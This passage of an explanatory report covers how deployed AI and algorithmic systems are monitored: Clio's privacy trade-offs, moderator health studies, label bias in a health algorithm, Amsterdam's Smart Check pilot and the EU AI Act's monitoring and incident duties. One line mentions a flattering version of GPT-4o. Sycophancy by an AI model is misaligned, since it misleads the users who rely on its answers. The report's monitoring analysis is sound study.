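Suppose the minimum group size is 50 accounts and a new fault affects 30 users. Their group is left out, so the analysts never learn of the fault. With a minimum of ten, the analysts would find it, but a group of ten people with a rare illness might be recognisable. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Leaving small groups out of published figures doesn't always conceal them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's level of frustration. If the published figures are 70% low and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must be high.

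When Anthropic looks for misuse, it gives up some privacy protections to get more detail. These runs skip the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's control of who sees the results. Used this way, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, so a monitor that examined them one at a time would have missed the scheme.

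Protecting privacy can also make the findings less accurate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio. They chose their own questions but received only descriptions and counts. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but people use Claude for different things than those in WildChat, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording was faulty.

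Before publishing the results, Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from them. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will hide more small groups.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. They found that an attacker could extract a targeted user's medical history in up to 65% of cases, despite the layered safeguards. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today, and that wider access for researchers gives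 people more reason to attempt such an attack.

The two results are compatible because the Imperial team tested one real release against people who could only read it, while Annamalai and colleagues tested the design against a more capable attacker. They argue that only a formal guarantee would be enough. The usual one is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system publishes. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions. Differential privacy would also remove more detail, because a result that barely changes without one person's data can't reveal a problem that only that person had.

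## Measuring how data affects people

A company that can trace a person's data through its datasets and models knows whom it may have affected, but not whether it did them good or harm. Human impact is the good or harm done to the people who supply data, label it or are subject to decisions based on it. Anyone who wants to measure it has to separate four things. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate:

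- Exposure is contact with the system. The model scores a woman's application.
- An error is a wrong output. The model flags her application although nothing is wrong with it.
- Harm means that she is worse off than she would have been without the system. Her first payment arrives a month late because an investigator is going through her bank statements.
- Benefit means that she is better off. The check catches a mistake that would later have left her in debt.

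Exposure and errors are the easiest to count, but neither implies harm. If an application is wrongly flagged and a second employee clears it the same afternoon, the error does almost no damage. Harm can also occur without any error. A content moderator who decides which violent videos to remove from a website may judge every one correctly and still be unable to sleep.

### Three groups of people

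| Group | Possible measurements | Who can make them |
|---|---|---|
| People whose data is taken | Number of people in a dataset, share who agreed, leaks, replies to requests | The company, outside auditors, the people themselves |
| People who label or moderate data | Pay, contracts, hours of distressing material, symptoms | Employers, their clients, unions, clinicians |
| People judged by a system | Errors in each group, delays, appeals, later health or income | The deployer, regulators, researchers, journalists |

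Most of the evidence about people whose data is taken covers their exposure, not any resulting harm. Auditors counted how often researchers used the DukeMTMC campus videos after their withdrawal, but nobody knows whether this use harmed anyone who was filmed. People rarely find out that a model has learned from their photographs, so they can't report any harm, and researchers don't know whom to ask.

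The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people one tool that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. They can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and it must reply within a month, or three months in complex cases. If many people send the same request, they can compare the answers and see what is missing.

### What the work does to moderators and labellers

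In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used such requests to find out how outsourcing firms treat the people who label and moderate data. Working with a moderators' union, they helped three workers in Kenya and two in Nigeria write to their employers, Teleperformance and Sama. The researchers argue that the GDPR protects the firms' African workers because both firms have offices in the EU.

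Four of the five workers had received a contract or letter of appointment after up to five months. In its documents, Teleperformance described two of them as customer service representatives, although both had moderated content and one had been told that the job was translation. A Sama document about one worker's duties didn't contain the words "content moderation" or any mention of disturbing material. Both firms offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted for five years after a worker left and were broad enough to cover working hours and tasks, which makes complaints and research harder. Teleperformance also told one worker that it deletes performance reviews and attendance records some time after people leave, which removes evidence about past conditions.

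The documents come from the employers, so they are strong evidence that such contracts exist, but five workers are too few to show how common they are. As clients of these firms, AI developers could get the same information much more easily. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites research suggesting that working conditions can improve when clients demand it.

Contracts describe working conditions but not their effects on health. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 content moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% for probable depression. The survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show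 how many would have had these symptoms in another job.

A second, smaller study by the same team did include a comparison group, made up of data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see distressing material. All the participants lived around Seattle, and trained interviewers assessed them as well:

| | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
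| PTSD, by interview | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaire suggested that a quarter of the moderators had PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. With groups this small, the gaps of about 11 points in the questionnaire results could easily be due to chance. The interviews are better evidence of harm. Moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, and their PTSD symptoms, though mild, were more severe on average (4.9 out of 80, compared with 0.04).

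Gauthier and colleagues found that the hours moderators spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their symptoms were. They conclude that workplace culture, stress and ways of coping also shape the risk. Exposure may still be harmful. Their analysis controlled for how much moderators suffered from intrusive memories of the material, and exposure may do its damage by causing those memories. Those who suffered most may also have quit before the survey. Earlier surveys they cite found more distress among people with more exposure.

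Counting hours or images is a poor substitute for asking data workers about their health. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a questionnaire item on how often data workers see graphic content. The answers can identify workers who need a health check, but they can't establish which workers are ill.

### When health cost stood in for health need

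The choice of label, the outcome that a model learns to predict, can harm the people a system judges. In the classic example, from 2019, US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input.

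In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

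This happened because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, how doctors treat Black patients, and how much those patients trust their doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need. Comparing the model's predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this problem.

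The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

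Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still identified many of the most expensive patients. The paper's best-known result is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This requires data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction.

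The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The new version was not yet in use, so the analysis could not measure its effect on patients' health.

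Human review corrected very little of the bias. Doctors could decide whether to enrol many of the patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office knew about such failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, with the help of an algorithm. Most were migrants or migrants' children. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations prompted by Amsterdam's own caseworkers also found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applications and choose them better, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to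 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, explains that staff would check each flagged application before investigating, and that another employee would make the final decision.

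The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model that show how much the verdict depends on the definition of fairness:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of applicants with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
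| Of flagged applicants, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have made all four rows equal. From these figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applications deserved investigation. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation in each group and 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applications, it flags 480 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 14% of its flags are wrong. Among 1,000 Dutch applications, it flags 376 correctly and 106 wrongly, so 22% are wrong. Unless the model is perfect, equal error rates lead to unequal results on other measures whenever the groups differ in the share of applications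 that deserve investigation.

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Applications that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western. For applications with nothing to investigate, the weights went the other way. On past applications, this nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags. The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction:

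| | Nationality more often flagged wrongly | Gender more often flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be correct. Label shift is a likely reason for the extra flags, since more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. As Lighthouse Reports points out, a higher threshold would have corrected this, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

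Chance may have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and the 3.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Biased labels may also have contributed, since the city admitted that deciding what deserves investigation was partly subjective. The accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a parallel human review, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening. If it had, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier decisions about other applicants.

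The official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

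Critics had objected long before the pilot. A council of benefit recipients and advocates called the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off. He thinks it is wrong in principle to judge people by data on others' past behaviour, and suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply.

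Defenders reply that human caseworkers are also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

The decision to stop was reasonable, since the model had met neither of its goals and the investigations had real consequences. But Berkers's criticism is fair too. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. De Zwart's objection is one of principle, so a successful pilot wouldn't have answered it.

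### Why small groups are hard to monitor

Amsterdam found the reversal because it calculated results separately for each group, a practice called subgroup monitoring. An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group, such as the frail patients in the earlier example.

Small groups give imprecise estimates. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 6 points, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes nearly 900 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 10% and 15%, a team needs about 680 cases in each group. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of fairness when a group is small.

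The choice of which error to measure can make the problem worse. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) defines *equal opportunity* as a requirement that a model find the same share of real cases in every group. This suits a sepsis alarm, because a missed case can be fatal. But if 4% of a group's 1,000 hospital visits involve sepsis, only 40 visits count towards the estimate. With a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

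The same limit applies to testing the combinations of traits that concern De Zwart. Five traits with two values each make 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 in each. Running 32 separate tests would also add false alarms, just as daily testing does.

A team can combine results from several months, which delays the alarm, or check more cases from small groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) took the second approach to the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. It compared possible labels on a sample of 1,024 patients, chosen to balance Black and White patients. If 12% of patients are Black, a random sample of that size would include about 123 Black patients.

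### Checking for bias without recording sensitive traits

Subgroup monitoring requires knowing who belongs to which group, but many organisations don't record ethnicity or religion, for legal reasons or to protect privacy. Leaving a trait out of a model's inputs doesn't prevent bias, as the cost algorithm showed. If nobody records the trait, nobody can measure the bias directly. Obermeyer and colleagues could do their study only because the hospital had asked patients about their race.

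One workaround is to guess the trait from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make differences look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 20%, and the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group. The measured rates will be 12% and 18%, so a gap of 10 points looks like 6. If wrong guesses are more common among people the model treats badly, the result could be distorted further. Asking a random sample of people to volunteer their ethnicity avoids guessing, but those who refuse may differ from those who answer.

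Another option is to leave sensitive records with the organization that holds them and have it run the test. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law barred Amsterdam from sharing applicants' data, so the reporters sent the city their code, and officials ran it and returned only totals. The totals showed that parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, which the city had never checked. However, the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

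### Complaints, field studies, trials and impact assessments

Complaints and appeals are easy to count, and they can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. But they come only from people who know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to object. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 Dutch speakers and 100 of 1,000 recent immigrants. If 40% of those Dutch speakers and 15% of those immigrants appeal, the office receives 20 justified appeals from Dutch speakers and 15 from immigrants, so immigrants appear to have fewer problems even though the office wrongly refuses them twice as often. A team can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

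Field studies, in which researchers observe or interview people where the system is in use, can explain how harm happens. A study might find that an applicant borrowed money while waiting for a delayed payment, which no error rate would show. Field studies are slow, usually cover few places, and can't easily separate the system's effects from other influences. The people Rao and colleagues consulted repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies, and the report lists how to define measures of benefit to people as another unsolved problem.

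Randomised trials, such as the alarm holdout described earlier, are the best way to tell whether a system caused a change, but they are rare in medical AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial (one that follows patients forward in time), and 12 had posted results. Three devices (0.2%) had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

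A search of one trial registry and one database of papers probably missed some studies. Many of the devices help with a small step, such as making a scan clearer, so detecting an effect on deaths would take a huge trial. Lunde's figures don't show that the other 1,354 devices fail to help patients, but for almost all of them, any claim that they help relies on indirect evidence.

Organisations can also use impact assessments to predict harm before it happens. Under HUDERIA, a voluntary method that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, organisations study a system's context, consult the people it may affect, assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, plan how to reduce them, and carry out regular reviews. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify who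 could be harmed and how, describe human oversight, and update the assessment when these details change.

Amsterdam assessed data protection and human rights, but the assessments did not predict what happened in the pilot. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred. An assessment is therefore most useful if it lists the measurements that would prove it wrong, and if someone revises it when the results come in. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists better judgment than staff and more equal treatment among its advantages.

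Repeating an assessment can also reveal a decline after an apparent success. Tighanimine and colleagues describe how Fairwork, a project that rates employers, assessed Sama. At first the company met none of the standards. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but it scored 3 in the next assessment.

### Is an accurate system a beneficial one?

Accuracy is much easier to measure than benefit, but it is evidence of benefit only in some cases. For example, if a hospital has 100 places in a programme that helps the sickest patients most, a model that identifies those patients more accurately will do more good with the same places.

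This works only if the label matches what people need. The cost algorithm was accurate, but it predicted the wrong thing. Someone must also act on the output, and the action must help. Suppose the earlier alarm flags 60 of the 100 patients who will deteriorate, nurses respond to half of those alerts, and treatment saves half of the patients they reach. The alarm then helps 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 patients. Raising its sensitivity to 80% would help 20. Keeping sensitivity at 60% and getting nurses to respond to 80% of alerts would help 24, but a team that measures only accuracy would miss this larger improvement.

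The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, including patients treated unnecessarily and the workers who labelled the data. It also counts correct identification as a benefit to the person identified, which is true of a sepsis alarm but less clear for a fraud model. If Smart Check had been perfectly accurate, nobody would have been investigated without cause, and some people would have avoided debts. Others would have lost money over honest mistakes, because national law obliges cities to impose penalties, according to an Amsterdam spokesperson who talked to the reporters. Whether correct identification benefits people therefore depends on the welfare rules, so measuring the model cannot settle the question.

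## Who must monitor, and who can stop a system

Measurements protect people only if somebody has to make them and somebody can act on them. Responsibility for monitoring means having to answer, under a law or a contract, if nobody measures a deployed system or nobody acts on the results. It is hard to assign because it depends on three powers that often lie with different parties: seeing the data, judging them, and switching the system off. For a sepsis alarm that a hospital buys from a vendor, the usual split is:

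| Party | What it can see | What it can judge | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (the vendor) | The model, its updates and any data customers send back | Whether an update or a fault in the software caused a change | Sales, and any copy it runs itself |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Scores, patients and diagnoses | Whether alerts are right on its own wards | Use on its own wards |
| Regulator | Reports, and documents it demands | Whether the system meets the law | Sale or use across a country |
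| User (a nurse) | One alert and one patient | Whether the alert fits that patient | Her own response to the alert |

The patient usually has none of these powers and may not know that the alarm exists.

Other systems divide the powers differently. Amsterdam both developed and used Smart Check, so one official could read the results and end the pilot. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020, but only Epic could change the model behind them. OpenAI held nearly all the power over the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users could complain or leave but could not restore the earlier version.

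### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides these duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. The Act also counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is such a product itself. This second group includes many medical devices. Most AI falls into neither group. When preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The shop's refund agent would probably be one of them.

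The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, providers must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. A provider that already monitors a product under another EU law can add these duties to its existing monitoring.

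Each provider must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is sensible, since a sepsis alarm and a hiring tool must be monitored for different signals, but regulators will find it harder to compare plans that follow no common format.

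The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

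Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these time limits:

| Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
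| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These time limits start when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never looks for missed sepsis cases may never learn of a death that a missed case contributed to, so a reporting duty alone would give providers a reason not to look. The duty to monitor in Article 72 removes most of that incentive.

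After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries and deaths. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly report to the Commission's AI Office rather than national regulators.

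Regulators can also stop a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal keeps further copies off the market, while a recall reaches copies already in use and can include disabling them. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

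### When these duties begin

Published accounts give different starting dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates incident reporting from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to AI in certain regulated products since August 2, 2026.

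The conflict comes from the wording of the law. The Act's general starting date is August 2, 2026, and the amending law postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so deployers' duties clearly start later. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention.

Even so, Articles 72 and 73 seem to have almost nothing to apply to yet. The rules that define a high-risk system, in Section 1, and the requirements that providers must check against, in Section 2, both start later. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, including every one on sale today, unless their design changes significantly from that date on.

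| Rule | General date in the law | Likely first date in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | The same |
| Providers' monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

The central bank's dates are therefore the better guide, although the law doesn't state them outright for Articles 72 and 73. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives those dates for high-risk rules in general. Regulators' powers under Article 79 have formally applied since August 2026, but the high-risk requirements have not begun, so nobody can be in breach of them.

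The exemption for older systems will matter for much longer than the postponement. If a vendor sells the first copy of an alarm in 2027, it can sell the same design to a private hospital in 2031 without any duty under Article 72. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030. (The Commission's page of frequently asked questions still gives older dates for existing systems, which conflict with the amended law.)

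Exempting unchanged designs makes sense for a product that stays safe if nobody alters it, but a predictive model can get worse without any change to its design. The exemption could also give vendors a reason to keep selling an old version, since significantly improving it would subject them to the full set of duties.

### Medical devices in the US and the UK

US regulation has concentrated on letting manufacturers change a device without seeking approval each time. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for an X-ray classifier might allow yearly retraining on new images if each new version finds at least 90% of the fractures in a test set of 2,000 X-rays. The manufacturer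 could then release those versions without a new application, but it would need one to make the classifier look for tumours.

Such a plan speeds up repairs but doesn't ensure that anyone notices when one is needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response, but this request didn't require anyone to monitor the devices.

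The FDA has since hired ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on November 18, 2026 and said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or list of hospitals, and the details of the contract come only from his remarks. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and some have begun to arrive. The evaluation method is meant to follow performance over time, which could reveal failures that staff don't notice and so don't report to the network.

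In September 2026, a UK national commission chaired by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner published its recommendations. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), released by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, groups them under three themes: proportionate regulation over a product's whole life; responsibility across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability. They are proposals, whereas the AI Act is already law, although its main duties have not yet taken effect.

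The emphasis on system-wide responsibility fits the way the three powers are split, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible. In the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues, defects passed through several teams because nobody was responsible for the whole chain. Sharing responsibility works only if each task has a named owner, and the people the commission consulted also wanted accountability to remain clear. The commission's chairs add that every recommendation should be judged by its effect on everyone, not just the majority. Monitoring to that standard would require separate results even for small groups.

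In *Sharp focus*, an article on who monitors medical AI after approval, Harvey (2026) writes that all three places are shifting oversight from approval to real-world use. Harvey argues that this could benefit patients and developers, but only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it. The description fits the AI Act less well, since the EU spent part of 2026 postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

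### Should monitoring be compulsory?

The case for making it compulsory rests on four claims:

1. A deployed system can do serious harm that nobody notices without measuring it.
2. The parties able to measure it often have too little reason to do so.
3. Some harms become visible only when many sites combine their results.
4. A legal duty would lead to monitoring that finds these harms and gets them repaired, at a reasonable cost.

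The evidence for hidden harm is strong, as the sepsis cases that Epic's first model missed at Michigan illustrate.

Vendors probably have weak incentives to monitor, though this is harder to prove. Suppose monitoring would cost a vendor $200,000 a year and prevent faults that cost patients and hospitals $1 million. If those faults cost the vendor only $50,000 in lost sales, it would save money by not monitoring. Hospitals could demand monitoring in their contracts, and a large hospital network might succeed. A small clinic has much less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

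Combining results matters most for rare harms. If a fault seriously injures one patient in every 50,000 visits, a hospital with 20,000 visits a year will see one case every two and a half years and may well attribute it to bad luck. Two hundred such hospitals will together see about 80 cases a year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of incident reports, along with holding providers accountable. But a voluntary network such as ECRI's can also combine results, so the need to combine them supports a legal duty only if too few hospitals or vendors take part.

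Most of the dispute is about whether a duty would work. The objection that has most influenced the law is cost. The EU justified its postponement partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which it blamed on late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Better preparation would remove the part of the burden caused by these delays, but staff would still have to check alerts. If reviewing an alert takes 15 minutes, the monthly sample of 200 takes 50 hours. A small hospital can't get the same precision from fewer cases, so the burden is heaviest for the hospitals least able to bear it. Twenty small hospitals with the same alarm could instead review ten alerts each, which takes two and a half hours, and let the vendor combine the results. This would reveal a fault that affects all of them, but could easily miss a broken data feed at one.

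Privacy is a stronger objection, especially when checking for bias requires data on people's ethnicity or health. The 2026 law lets more providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, but only if no other data would be good enough, nobody outside the organisation has access, and the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. A hospital that relies on this permission therefore can't send patients' ethnicity to the vendor, but it can calculate the error rate for each group itself and send only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the reporters. The deletion requirement is a bigger obstacle to monitoring over several years, because a later check may need the same data.

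Critics can also object that a law shouldn't require what nobody knows how to do, and NIST's workshops found little agreement on methods. The objection holds for a chatbot that summarises contracts, because the provider would report an error rate that nobody could rely on. For a sepsis alarm, however, reviewing a random sample of patients gives a usable estimate. A sensible law would require error rates where correct answers are available, and start with logs, complaints and incident reports elsewhere.

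Even with good methods, a company might write a monitoring plan, file it and change nothing. If its monitor raises no alarm for five years, the system may be excellent or the monitor may be broken. Regulators can find out which by planting a known fault, such as 50 records with the wrong units in a test copy of the data feed, and timing how long someone takes to respond. Such tests need skilled staff. Under the 2026 law, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's normal budget process.

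Vendors who object that monitoring exposes commercial secrets can publish error rates and keep their code private, because a hospital can measure how often an alarm is right without knowing how it works. Schabacker compares the disclosure he wants to a nutrition label. When a regulator needs to see inside a system, it can keep what it learns confidential. The AI Office, for instance, must protect business secrets when it publishes a decision against a company, although it has to name the company and give the decision's main content. Vendors may still fear that honest error rates will send buyers to competitors that measure less, which is a reason to impose the same duty on all vendors.

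Requiring monitoring therefore seems justified for systems that can seriously harm people who have no say in their use, provided that someone can determine the correct answers. For other systems, the case for requiring more than logs and incident reports is much weaker because the monitoring methods are not ready.

### A fault that only the vendor can diagnose

Suppose a hospital in the EU buys a newly designed sepsis alarm in 2029, when all these duties apply. One month, the share of correct alerts falls from 25% to 14%. Staff confirm that sepsis is as common as before and that laboratory results reach the software correctly. They then run 500 old records through the alarm again. The model should always give the same score for the same record, but 120 scores differ from the saved ones. Something inside the vendor's software must have changed, but the hospital can't see what.

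The hospital can still decide whether to switch the alarm off, because that depends on how well patients would do without it. Suppose the alarm used to help 15 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, and now helps about 8. If nurses can do extra rounds that would help 10, the hospital should switch the alarm off. If the hospital has no nurses to spare, switching the alarm off would leave those 8 patients without help. These figures will be rough, and the hospital can compare them quickly only if it has already planned its fallback.

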